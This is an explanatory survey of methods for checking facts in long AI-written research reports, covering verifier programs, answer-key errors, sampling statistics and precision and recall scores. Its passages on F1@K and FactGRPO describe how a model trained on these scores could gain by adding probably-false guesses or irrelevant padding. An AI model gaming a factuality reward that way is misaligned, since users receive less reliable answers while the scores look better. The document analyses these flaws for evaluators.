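A score of 90.9% means 130 correct verdicts out of 143, so by the end the experts must have caught at least 107 of the 120 planted errors, or 89%. They had caught at most 73% alone, so they became better at finding errors. It is harder to tell whether they also became too quick to reject sound claims, because they could have reached the final score while wrongly rejecting anywhere from none to 13 of the 23 supported claims.

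An obvious worry is that the experts were simply deferring to the program. The results from the first round of auditing suggest otherwise. Expert and program initially gave different verdicts on 63 of the hidden claims:

| Who was right at first | Claims | Expert ended with the program's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| Expert | 23 | 4 (17%) |

The experts usually accepted good corrections and resisted bad ones. Of the 143 hidden claims, the experts alone judged 87 correctly and the program alone judged 104 correctly. After auditing, the experts judged 115 correctly.

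Both the experts and the program also misjudged 16 claims, and the experts corrected none of them, because the procedure audits a claim only when the two disagree. An error they share stays in the answer key until a better challenger disputes it.

The study also can't rule out that the programs' arguments swayed the experts on claims other than the planted errors. A search can expose a planted error, but a claim that one scheduling method is the "most promising" has no definite flaw to find, so a fluent argument might carry more weight there. No comparison group reviewed the claims a second time without seeing the program's case, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from new evidence and how much from extra time. The experts knew that the programs could be wrong, but they also knew which rationale was the program's, and hiding the source would be a simple improvement.

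Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that repeated audits could gradually fit the benchmark to how the challengers reason and search. They plan a fresh expert audit whenever accumulated changes exceed 5% of the verdicts.

### Reading documents instead of snippets

The two strongest challengers in the study were versions of DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own verification program. It first reads the whole report to work out what a claim means in context. It then writes up to five search queries, retrieves documents and has a smaller model summarise them. Because a summary may leave out an important detail, the program also asks specific follow-up questions about each document. If the evidence is still insufficient, it can run a second round of searches before giving a verdict and a rationale.

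The table compares it with other verifiers on the 621 claims, with every verifier running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. SAFE, VeriScore and FIRE work mainly from snippets. GPT-Researcher is a general deep research agent that Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues adapted for verification.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Share of supported claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that were supported | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
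| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | 71.9% | negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% | negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | 69.2% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | 76.4% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% | $1.16 |

DeepFact-Eval beats SAFE by 27.5 points and GPT-Researcher by 14.3. About 59% of the test claims were supported, so a program that accepted every claim would have done at least as well as any of the snippet-based programs. Those programs tend to reject a claim when no single snippet states it, but the evidence for a research claim is often spread across a document. GPT-Researcher instead accepts almost any claim that its sources discuss in similar terms. Letting it search more deeply raised the cost to $0.28 per claim without improving its accuracy.

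These errors would distort a factual precision score. Suppose the heat pump report's true precision is 0.90 and each verifier errs at the same rates as in this test. SAFE would then give the report about 0.38, DeepFact-Eval 0.82 and GPT-Researcher 0.96.

Reading whole documents explains only part of the 27.5-point gap. The comparison counted a sentence as unsupported if SAFE rejected any one of its claims, which puts methods that split sentences into many claims at a disadvantage. DeepFact-Eval also benefited from having helped revise the answer key, since some of the final labels were chosen because an expert found its rationale convincing. Its lead over GPT-Researcher is imprecise because the test claims come from only 15 reports. Resampling those reports gave a 95% interval of 7 to 23 points.

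DeepFact-Eval still misses details in long sentences. One report said that researchers had used several sets of "multi-hop" questions, which take more than one step to answer, and listed Natural Questions among them. The program confirmed that the researchers had used all the sets, but missed that most of the questions in Natural Questions take a single step.

At $1.16 per claim, checking the whole heat pump report would cost about $350. Verifying related claims in groups of ten would cut this to about $63, but accuracy would fall by seven points.

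### One claim at a time or the whole answer?

A model judge can also compare a whole answer with a reference text and give one verdict. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested whether listing the claims first makes that verdict more accurate. The judge labeled each answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported, and an answer that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported. Zhang kept the judge, the texts and the level of detail in the instructions the same, and varied what the judge had to break into claims.

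The differences were largest on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose full answers cover several interpretations. Half of the test answers were copies of the reference, and the rest gave only half of the required information.

| What the judge breaks into claims | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Nothing (it judges the answer as a whole) | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
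| The reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |
| Both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |

Splitting the answer into claims, as FActScore and its successors do, gave the worst results. A judge that checks the answer's claims one by one can confirm all of them without noticing what is missing. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers this way, but 87% when it listed the reference's claims and looked for each one in the answer. Listing the reference's claims used 28% to 29% more tokens than judging the answer as a whole.

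On TruthfulQA, by contrast, breaking the answer into claims was slightly more accurate than judging it whole, by 0.5 to 3.3 points depending on the judge. The wrong answers in this dataset are common misconceptions that contradict the reference, and Zhang hypothesizes that going through the claims one by one may help a judge spot contradictions.

The ASQA result also depends on counting an incomplete answer as a failure. Zhang relabelled 60 of the answers by hand and called nine of the incomplete ones "supported", because everything in them was correct. One gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution but not the date Congress passed it. Under the new labels, breaking up the answer came first with all three judges and breaking up the reference came last. The margins were only a few answers and rest on one person's labels, but they show how much the best method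 depends on whether the evaluation tests completeness as well as correctness.

For the heat pump report, this means splitting the report to measure factual precision and splitting the list of 40 required facts to measure factual recall. The answers in Zhang's experiment were short and came with a reference, so it is weak evidence of whether a judge could assess 6,000 words at once.

### Errors in the answer key

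All these accuracy figures depend on the benchmark's labels being right. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) checked the labels of 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Four language models judged every example. When at least one disagreed with the human label, three further model judges assessed its reasoning, and the researchers manually examined the 344 examples that passed all three.

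The model was wrong in only 68 of the 344 cases. Another 117 had the wrong label, and 159 were ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, a document about football used the names "United" and "Red Devils". Readers who know that both refer to Manchester United would say that the document supports the claim, while others might not. Rounding caused about a tenth of the ambiguous cases. For example, it is unclear whether a source that gives 1,000.3 supports a claim of 1,000.

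Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of the verifiers. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth out of nine. OpenAI's o1 scored 72.7 to MiniCheck's 73.4 before these changes, and 85.4 to MiniCheck's 81.2 after them. A lead of a point or two on an uncorrected benchmark is therefore very weak evidence that one verifier is better than another.

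Together, the wrong and ambiguous examples made up about 16% of the collection, but Seo and colleagues warn against applying that figure to the original benchmarks because they had already filtered out many unclear examples and balanced the labels. They also checked only examples where a model disagreed with the label, so they would have missed any error that all four models shared. Audit-then-Score has the same limitation.

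Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues found similar problems when they tested DeepFact-Eval on older benchmarks. Its verdicts differed from 90 of 200 labels in ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions. When specialists re-examined 30 of the disputed claims without seeing either verdict, they agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. One disputed label was "correct" for the claim that an in-memory database does not save data to disk, although many do.

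The researchers' estimate of DeepFact-Eval's accuracy on SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims, is less convincing. DeepFact-Eval matched 84.6% of the benchmark's labels, and the researchers raised this to an estimated 94.7% after reviewing the 29 disagreements. In 12 of these, they judged that the benchmark's evidence did not justify its label. They counted DeepFact-Eval as correct in all 12, although a label can be right even when the evidence given for it is poor. For the other 17, experts compared the evidence from the benchmark and DeepFact-Eval without knowing which was which. They could settle only ten, and they preferred the benchmark in six of those.

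## Deciding how many claims to check

Running DeepFact-Eval on the whole heat pump report would cost about $350, and specialists would cost more than ten times as much. An evaluator with less to spend can check all 300 claims with a cheaper verifier, or check some of them carefully. The cheaper verifier may be biased, and checking more claims doesn't reduce that bias. Carefully checking only 60 claims leaves 240 unchecked, and the 60 may not be representative of the whole report. An evaluator can estimate the size of both errors and partly correct the verifier's bias.

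### What a check costs

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for deep research reports that includes a low-cost citation checker. The checker runs on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and saves money by grouping claims that cite the same web page and reading only the most relevant passages of that page. Checking 1,000 claims costs $12.84 without these shortcuts, $3.46 with grouping alone and $0.95 with both. At the lowest price, checking the heat pump report would cost about 29 cents.

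The checker was right about 77.0% of the claims in a human-labelled test set. That set held 82 supported claims and only 5 unsupported ones, so a program that accepted everything would have scored 94%. The checker made 20 mistakes, of which at most 5 can be wrong acceptances, so it must have rejected at least 15 of the supported claims. It scored 88.5% on a second set, for which the researchers made false claims by negating supported ones or changing their numbers, but such errors are probably easier to spot than natural ones.

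Citation checking also leaves some claims unchecked. In the reports that Han and colleagues examined, only 62.5% of the claims they classed as verifiable had their own citation. For the rest, the program looks for an earlier sentence whose citation seems to cover the claim, which raises coverage to about 91%. It doesn't check claims with no identifiable source, such as an uncited installation cost of £9,000.

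*FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) saves money by not searching for every claim. A model extracts claims from many sentences at once and labels each claim from memory. If the label is definite and the model gave it a high enough probability, the program accepts it. Otherwise, the program searches the web and downloads whole pages, which averaged about 7,000 words, compared with 24 for a search snippet. In tests on responses by 13 models, 58% to 78% of claims needed no search.

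Wan and colleagues report that FaStfact uses an average of 5,615 tokens per response, against 22,848 for VeriScore and 49,622 for SAFE. However, another table in the paper gives averages of 15,000 to 30,000 tokens for the four models whose responses make up the benchmark, so FaStfact may save few or no tokens compared with VeriScore. FaStfact's average score, which reflects both accuracy and the number of claims, was 0.780, close to the human annotators' 0.792. But the annotators were correcting FaStfact's output, which probably brought the two scores closer together. On biographies, FaStfact's scores were too high, averaging 0.677 against the annotators' 0.522.

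*VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) checks claims in fewer steps than VeriScore. For a typical answer with 14 sentences and 23 claims, VeriScore makes 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches and 23 more model calls to verify them. VeriFastScore searches once per sentence, then gives the answer and all the search results to a small model, which lists the claims and its verdicts in a single pass. The average times in the paper add up to 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 for VeriFastScore, which makes VeriFastScore 4.5 times faster, although the paper's headline figure is 6.6.

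The first author checked 401 of VeriFastScore's claims by hand and found the wrong verdict on 8.5% of them. In about three-quarters of these mistakes, the model had accepted an unsupported claim. It also missed claims in 29% of the answers, and in half of those cases it had extracted claims only from the last few sentences. The answers averaged fewer than 400 tokens, but the heat pump report has about 8,000, so an evaluator would have to feed it in a section at a time. Rajendhran and colleagues also trained the model to reproduce the verdicts of VeriScore, which did poorly on research reports in the DeepFact test.

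Human specialists are far slower. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues needed more than 400 expert-hours, including later audits, for the 944 claims in DeepFact, or at least 25 minutes per claim. They paid outside experts about $30 an hour, which comes to roughly $13 per claim.

| Method | Evidence | Cost per claim | Cost for 300 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFastScore (search fees only) | Search snippets | $0.0005 | $0.14 |
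| DEER's checker | Cited sources | $0.001 | $0.29 |
| FaStfact | The model's memory, then web pages | $0.006 to $0.01 | $1.70 to $2.90 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | Documents found by searching | $0.21 | $63 |
| DeepFact-Eval | Documents found by searching | $1.16 | $348 |
| Specialists, including audits | Anything they can find | $13 | $3,800 |

The FaStfact figures are for responses by the four models in its benchmark. The cheap methods don't measure quite the same thing as the expensive ones. DEER's checker, for example, tests only whether the cited source supports a claim.

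### Checking a random sample

Suppose that the housing association pays a specialist to check 60 of the 300 claims, chosen at random, and 6 turn out to be wrong. The natural estimate of the report's error rate is 10%, or 30 claims. A different 60 would probably have given a different figure, so the estimate needs a range. One standard choice is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

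Here p is the error rate in the sample, n is the number of claims checked, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.10 and n = 60, the interval runs from about 5% to 20%, so the report could plausibly contain anywhere from about 15 to 60 wrong claims.

This formula assumes that the sample is a tiny part of the whole, but the specialist has already read a fifth of the claims. The *finite-population correction* allows for this by multiplying the margin of error by

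√((N − n)/(N − 1))

where N is the total number of claims. For 60 claims out of 300 it is 0.90, which narrows the interval to about 5% to 19%.

If n checks find no errors, the report's error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 5% for 60 checks. Allowing for the size of the report lowers this limit slightly. If 13 of the 300 claims, or 4.3%, were wrong, a random sample of 60 would miss all 13 about one time in twenty.

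The number of checks needed for a given precision depends little on the length of the text. If about 10% of claims are wrong, estimating the error rate to within five percentage points either way takes about 95 checks for the heat pump report, which has 300 claims. A report with 3,000 claims would need about 132. Narrowing the margin to three points for the heat pump report would raise the number of checks from about 95 to about 169, which would take some 70 hours of specialist time.

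*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested partial checking on summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical papers. Three raters judged whether the source supported each clause of 120 summaries. Judging clause by clause made the raters more consistent than scoring whole summaries, but it was also more work. The researchers therefore simulated a lighter workload by keeping only a random share of each rater's judgements.

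Using only half the judgements barely changed the ranking of the summaries. The Kendall's tau correlation with the full ranking was 0.89, which means that roughly 19 out of 20 pairs of summaries stayed in the same order. However, the raters' scores for the same summary varied more as the share of judgements used fell.

The precision of a sample depends mainly on how many claims it contains, so "check half" is not a rule for long reports. Half of one of these summaries is a small number of clauses because they averaged only 205 to 227 words. Checking 60 claims from a long report may give a better estimate than checking half of a short summary.

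Krishna and colleagues also found that partial checking was more accurate when each rater received a different random selection. If three specialists each check a different 60 claims from the heat pump report, they cover 180 in total. It would be sensible to have them all check a few of the same claims, since otherwise nobody can tell whether they apply the same standard.

### Choosing claims by importance and risk

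A random sample of 60 claims has only a one-in-five chance of including any given crucial claim, such as the £9,000 installation cost. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues dealt with this in DeepFact by choosing claims based on importance and risk.

Their scheme gives each claim an importance score from 1 to 5. A score of 5 means the report's main conclusion would fail without the claim, 3 means the claim provides secondary support, and 1 means it is irrelevant or redundant. Each level has a quota. In their example, 40% of the sample comes from level 5, 35% from level 4, 20% from level 3, 5% from level 2 and none from level 1. If a level has too few claims to fill its quota, claims from other levels fill the remaining places.

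Within a level, the choice of claims depends on risk. An automatic verifier first labels every claim as accepted, rejected or uncertain. Accepted claims have a weight of 1, and the others have a higher weight, so a random draw is more likely to pick them.

Deliberately checking the claims most likely to be wrong is a good way to find serious errors, but it makes the raw error rate misleading. Excluding the planted errors, 27% of the claims in DeepFact's test set were unsupported. Because the claims were selected this way, that figure can't be used as the error rate for deep research reports in general.

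Weighting can correct for this. The *inclusion probability* of a claim is its chance of ending up in the sample, and each checked claim should count as 1 divided by that probability. Suppose that a cheap verifier flags 60 of the heat pump report's 300 claims as doubtful and passes the other 240. A specialist then checks 60 claims, most of them doubtful:

| Group | Claims in report | Claims checked | Found wrong | Weight of each | Estimated wrong in report |
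|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 36 | 12 | 60/36 = 1.67 | 20 |
| Passed | 240 | 24 | 1 | 240/24 = 10 | 10 |
| Total | 300 | 60 | 13 | | 30 |

The raw error rate is 13/60, or 22%. The weighted estimate is 30/300, or 10%.

A third of that estimate comes from one wrong claim among the 24 that the verifier had passed. If the specialist had found no wrong claims among those 24, the estimate would have been 6.7%, and with two it would have been 13.3%. Sampling that concentrates heavily on likely errors therefore gives an imprecise estimate of the overall rate, even after weighting.

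Weighting also can't account for claims that had no chance of selection. With a quota of zero for level 1, the result describes only levels 2 to 5. An evaluator who copies DeepFact's scheme also has to be careful with its formula, which divides a claim's weight by the total weight of its level. The paper calls this the inclusion probability, but it is the chance of being picked in a single draw. If a level has 100 equally weighted claims and the evaluator picks 20, the formula gives 1% for each claim, when the true inclusion probability is 20%. With unequal weights there is no simple formula, but the evaluator can estimate the probability by having a computer repeat the whole draw thousands of times and count how often each claim appears.

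These problems didn't affect Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues because they were building a test for verifiers, not measuring how often reports are wrong. An evaluator who wants to do both could check every level 5 claim and a random sample of the others, and weight only the sampled claims.

Disagreement between two checkers can also help evaluators decide which claims deserve more effort, as in DeepFact's audits of disputed verdicts. DeepFact later replayed those audits as if the experts had reviewed only some of the disputes. After three rounds, accuracy on the hidden test claims was 76.2% with a quarter of the disputes reviewed, 85.3% with half, 89.5% with three-quarters and 90.9% with all of them, so reviewing the last quarter added only 1.4 percentage points.

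### Correcting for an imperfect verifier

Suppose that the association instead runs a cheap verifier on all 300 claims, and it flags 45 of them, or 15%. Some of those claims will be sound, and some wrong claims will have passed. The verifier's *sensitivity* is the share of wrong claims that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of sound claims that it passes. If the true error rate is e, then

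flagged rate = sensitivity × e + (1 − specificity) × (1 − e)

Solving for e gives

e = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the true error rate is 0.05/0.7, or about 7%, which means about 21 claims are wrong. The verifier caught 17 of them and wrongly flagged 28 correct ones, so most of its warnings were false alarms. DeepFact-Eval had similar rates in its own test, passing 88% of supported claims and rejecting roughly three-quarters of unsupported ones.

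The estimated error rate depends heavily on the specificity. With the same 45 flags, the estimate would be 13% if the specificity were 0.95 and zero if it were 0.85. Changing the sensitivity to 0.7 or 0.9 would only move the estimate to 8% or 6%. Specificity matters more when most claims are correct, because even a small rate of false alarms then produces many flags.

The size of the verifier's own test therefore matters. DEER's test set has 82 supported claims, so a specificity of 0.9 measured on them would have a margin of error of more than six percentage points. The set has only five unsupported claims, far too few for a useful estimate of sensitivity. Both rates may also differ for other kinds of text. A verifier that performs well on biographies may raise many more false alarms on a report full of local figures.

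It is safer to measure the verifier's mistakes on the report itself. The cheap verifier judges all 300 claims, and a specialist checks a random 60 of them. *Prediction-powered inference*, which statisticians introduced in 2023, is a general method for combining the two sets of judgements. For an error rate, the estimate is

share wrong in sample + λ × (share flagged in whole report − share flagged in sample)

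The second part corrects for chance differences between the sample and the whole report. If a higher share of claims is flagged in the sample than in the whole report, the sample probably has a higher share of errors too, so the estimate is lowered. λ sets how much the estimate relies on the verifier. At λ = 0, it uses only the specialist's sample. At λ = 1, the original version of the method, it equals the error rate the verifier finds in the whole report plus the verifier's average mistake in the sample.

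Suppose the verifier flagged 10 of the 60 sampled claims, and the specialist found 4 wrong, 3 of which the verifier had flagged. The margins below are approximate and leave out the finite-population correction.

| Method | Estimated error rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist's sample alone (λ = 0) | 6.7% | ±6.3 points |
| Full reliance on the verifier (λ = 1) | 5.0% | ±8.9 points |
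| Best value for these data (λ = 0.28) | 6.2% | ±5.7 points |

Relying fully on the verifier makes the estimate worse. The verifier disagreed with the specialist on 8 claims when only 4 were wrong, so it added more noise than it removed. The best λ depends on how closely the verifier's flags track the real errors. Here it gives a small improvement, equivalent to having the specialist check about 73 claims instead of 60, and a more accurate verifier would help more.

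The same method works for other quantities, such as the difference in error rate between two models. But it corrects the verifier only to the specialist's standard, and specialists miss errors too, as DeepFact showed with its hidden claims.

### One report or thirty

A developer usually wants to know how often a model makes mistakes in general, not how many mistakes are in one report. Even with a perfect verifier, checking all 300 claims in the heat pump report would give the exact number of mistakes in that report but little information about the model's overall error rate.

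Errors in the same report often have a common cause. If the model misread one study of running costs, a dozen claims might be wrong. It may also be much less accurate about pension law than about heat pumps. Errors clustered in this way in the investment memos discussed earlier.

A standard formula converts a clustered sample into the number of independent claims that would be equally informative:

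effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of claims, m is the number from each report, and ρ (rho) measures how alike claims from the same report are, from 0 (no more alike than claims from different reports) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.05, which is fairly low, 300 claims from one report give as much information as about 19 independent claims, while ten claims from each of 30 reports give as much as about 207. The evaluator also can't estimate ρ from a single report, so they wouldn't know how few independent claims the 300 were equivalent to.

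Spreading the checks across more reports makes checking harder, because a specialist has to understand each new report and may not know its subject. In a pilot for DeepFact, even a small change of topic made checking slower and less reliable. For example, a PhD-level researcher who worked on training language models by reinforcement learning struggled with a report on how models use retrieved documents.

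An evaluator with claims from several reports can allow for clustering by resampling whole reports. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues used this method on the 15 reports in DeepFact's test set. They drew 15 reports at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference in accuracy between two verifiers on all the claims in that draw. They did this 20,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Resampling individual claims would have treated all 621 as independent and probably given too narrow a range. The method fails with only one report, because every draw returns that same report and the range has no width.

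## Scoring accuracy and completeness together

The housing association knows that about 10% of the heat pump report's claims are wrong, so it can judge how far to trust them, but it still doesn't know what the report leaves out. A report containing only the sentence "Heat pumps run on electricity" would have a factual precision of 1.00.

Padding raises precision too. If the model added 100 true statements about the history of central heating to its 300 claims, precision would rise from 270/300, or 0.90, to 370/400, or 0.925. All 30 errors would still be there, and the additions wouldn't help the reader decide whether to replace the boilers.

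*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil. The verifier accepted at least 93% of the claims in this answer.

### F1@K

The developers of SAFE introduced a score in 2024 that also rewards a text for containing enough supported claims. The evaluator chooses a number K, and a text with K or more supported claims gets full marks for recall. If T is the number of claims in the text and S is the number with support, then

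P = S/T

R = min(1, S/K)

F1@K = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that is low if either is low. The table compares a short text, A, with a longer one, B.

| Text | Supported claims | Precision | F1@K at K = 20 | F1@K at K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| B | 48 of 60 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

Text A is narrowly ahead at K = 20, but B leads from K = 21 and is far ahead at K = 64. The texts are the same throughout, so the ranking depends on how long the evaluator thinks an answer should be.

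Evaluators often set K to the median number of claims in answers from a group of models. This median measures how much those models usually write, which may have little to do with what a complete answer requires. For the heat pump report, any K up to 270 gives a recall of 1.00, although the report contains only 28 of the 40 required facts.

F1@K can also reward guessing. When S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K). Adding a claim then raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being accepted is above S/(T + K), which is half the current score. For text A at K = 64, this threshold is 18/84, or 21%, so a model trained to maximise the score would gain by adding claims that are probably false. Once S reaches K, recall can't rise further, and an extra claim helps only if it is more likely to be accepted than the average claim already in the text.

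### Five training methods, retested

Developers use scores like these to train models to be more factual, so flaws in the scores can carry over to the models. Amatya and colleagues retested five such training methods, whose inventors had each used different models, data and metrics. They applied all five to one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compared the resulting models with the original on biographies, general factual instructions and two sets of short questions.

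No method was significantly better than the original model overall. The only two significant gains, by the methods FAITH and FactGRPO, were on biographies after a filter had removed irrelevant claims. FAITH raised precision from 0.28 to 0.37, but only because it had trained the model to answer in a few words, with an average of 0.4 supported claims per biography. FAITH's F1@K was 0.04, compared with 0.33 for the original model. FactGRPO raised F1@K by 0.017, a gain that was significant at K = 20 but not at K = 23.

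This is fairly weak evidence against the methods themselves. Amatya and colleagues trained each one only once, on a single small model, and gave FactGRPO about a tenth of its published training. Their findings about the scores are more useful here. They changed one part of the evaluation at a time:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Leave out irrelevant claims | Precision falls by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general instructions |
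| Check biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results | Precision falls by about 20 points, and the ranking of methods changes |
| Raise K from 5 to 29 | The original model's F1@K on biographies falls from 0.44 to 0.33 |
| Replace the model that grades short answers | Up to a third of the grades on TruthfulQA change |

The first two rows leave out FAITH, whose answers were too short to be affected in the same way. Changing K did not change how the methods ranked on biographies, probably because all except FAITH produced answers of similar length. K matters more when comparing texts like A and B, where one has three times as many claims as the other.

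Amatya and colleagues conclude that the evidence source, K and the judge each moved the results more than any training method did. That is true if it refers to improvements. But on TruthfulQA, the training methods FAITH and FactGRPO lowered accuracy by 25 and 18 points, while changing the judge moved it by at most 6.

Two runs of VeriScore on the same responses, with no changes to the evaluation, produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. Scores also depended on how responses with no claims were counted. FAITH's precision on general instructions was 0.10 when these responses scored zero and 0.78 when they were left out.

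Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic labels. Where they agreed with each other, they upheld 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, so the reported precision is probably too low. They upheld 99% of the relevance filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. The filter evidently removed many relevant claims, so the falls of 4 to 15 points overstate how much padding there was.

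FactGRPO shows how a training reward can favor padding. Its reward depends mainly on the share of claims that are supported, whether or not they answer the question, and it rose with the number of irrelevant claims in a response. It is less clear whether the training made models pad more. After FactGRPO training, 36% of biographies contained irrelevant but supported claims, the lowest share among the methods that still gave long answers. On general instructions, though, the relevance filter reduced FactGRPO's precision more than any other method's.

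### Nuggets and the pyramid method

A better measure of completeness starts with a list of the facts that the text should contain. This idea is more than two decades old and comes from TREC, a series of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In TREC's question-answering track, each question had a set of facts, or *nuggets*, that a correct answer should include.

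*CoverageBench* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) traces current practice to the *pyramid method*, developed for scoring summaries. Several assessors separately identify the information an ideal summary would contain, and each piece has a weight equal to the number of assessors who named it. Suppose four people do this for the heat pump report. All four name the installation cost, two name the noise and one names the refrigerant. A report that covers noise and refrigerant but not cost has two of the three facts but only 3/7 of the weight.

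Writing nuggets and checking answers for them by hand is slow. In TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, where systems find documents and write answers based on them, organisers tested a program called AutoNuggetizer. It uses a language model both to write the nuggets and to decide which answers contain them, a step called *assignment*. According to *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025), this made it practical to score every submission on all 301 topics, and the systems' overall scores agreed strongly with manual evaluation. Agreement was stronger, especially on individual topics, when people wrote the nuggets and only assignment was automatic. So if people can do only part of the work, it makes sense for them to write the nuggets.

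*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) compares three partly or fully automatic settings with a manual one, in which people edited the nuggets and assigned them to answers. Automating the steps before assignment had the most effect on the strictest score, which counts only essential nuggets that an answer fully contains. Scores for how many parts of the topic an answer covered were more stable, unless the assignment step changed.

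Three recent TREC collections average 14 to 16 nuggets per question, far fewer than the 300 or so criteria per task in DRBench Pro. With so few nuggets, each one accounts for about 7% of an unweighted score, which is coarse for a 6,000-word report.

### Who decides what belongs on the list

Two evaluators can agree about every sentence in the heat pump report and still give it different recall scores if they use different lists of required facts, so it matters where the list comes from.

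| Starting point | How the list is made | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | A model extracts facts from documents about the topic | It inherits the documents' gaps, errors and trivia |
| The question | A person or model works out what a good answer would need | It depends on what that person or model thinks of |
| Pooled answers | Assessors collect facts from what several systems found or wrote | It leaves out anything that every system missed |

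If the sources are mostly manufacturers' brochures, the list will probably include a lot about efficiency but little about noise. A list based on the question might include noise but omit a local problem, such as an electricity connection too weak for 120 heat pumps. A pooled list would also omit the connection if none of the systems had found it, which would make every report look more complete than it was.

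TREC's recent report-writing tasks use a form of pooling. People write the nuggets as questions and answers, using documents that the participating systems retrieved or cited. This keeps the nuggets realistic, because at least one system found each document. However, a system that uses an unusual but valuable source may get no credit for it unless that source is in the pool.

An expert's own answer is another possible starting point, but it may be incomplete too. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 clinicians' notes, which other researchers use as reference answers, with transcripts of the consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one material way, and the notes averaged 7 to 11 differences, depending on the collection. Clinicians may have left out some facts on purpose, since a good clinical note is concise.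 But a program that treats these notes as complete would penalise another note for including something the clinician forgot.

People also differ about what a complete answer needs, which is a matter for the section on human raters.

### Weighting facts by importance

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, build the list automatically and give more weight to important facts. Their program retrieves documents about the question, extracts facts from them and merges duplicates. A model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps to answer the question) and for salience (how central it is to the topic). The program rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and adds them, with adjustable weights. The final score is

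weighted recall = total importance of covered facts ÷ total importance of all facts

Here is how it might work with three facts about heat pumps:

| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance | In the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation cost per home | 5 | 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 | No |
| Noise outside the home | 4 | 3 | 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 | Yes |
| Year of the first heat pump | 2 | 2 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | Yes |

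Ordinary recall is 2/3, or 0.67. Weighted recall is 1.75/3.75, or 0.47, because the missing fact matters most.

Importance ratings are a weak point. When Fox and colleagues had two advanced models grade the importance of the same medical details, the models barely agreed more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.66 with written grading rules, although that test used a different pair of models and different details. Evaluators who weight facts should therefore probably write down what makes a fact essential before any person or model starts rating.

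Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do substantially better on precision than on recall. They tested six models, mostly small ones from 2024 and 2025, and found this pattern on biographies and on a varied set of writing tasks. But on LongFact, a set of questions across 38 topics, three of the six had higher recall than precision. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which wrote the longest answers, had 44% recall and 29% precision.

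Their absolute figures also need careful interpretation. They report a precision of 8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on biographies. Amatya and colleagues, who extracted claims with a similar method, measured 35% for the same model when checking against web search results and 14% when checking against the subject's Wikipedia article. The prompts were not identical, but the gap is so large that most of it probably comes from how much evidence each verifier had.

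### Matching the list to the text

The next step is to determine which of the listed facts the text contains. In *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) compared three ways to do this when the facts come from a set of source documents.

- **Comparing statements.** A model splits the text and the sources into short statements and checks which ones follow from which.
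- **Asking questions.** A model writes questions about the material, answers them from the text and from the sources, and compares the answers.
- **A single prompt.** A model reads everything at once and lists the facts that are covered and missing.

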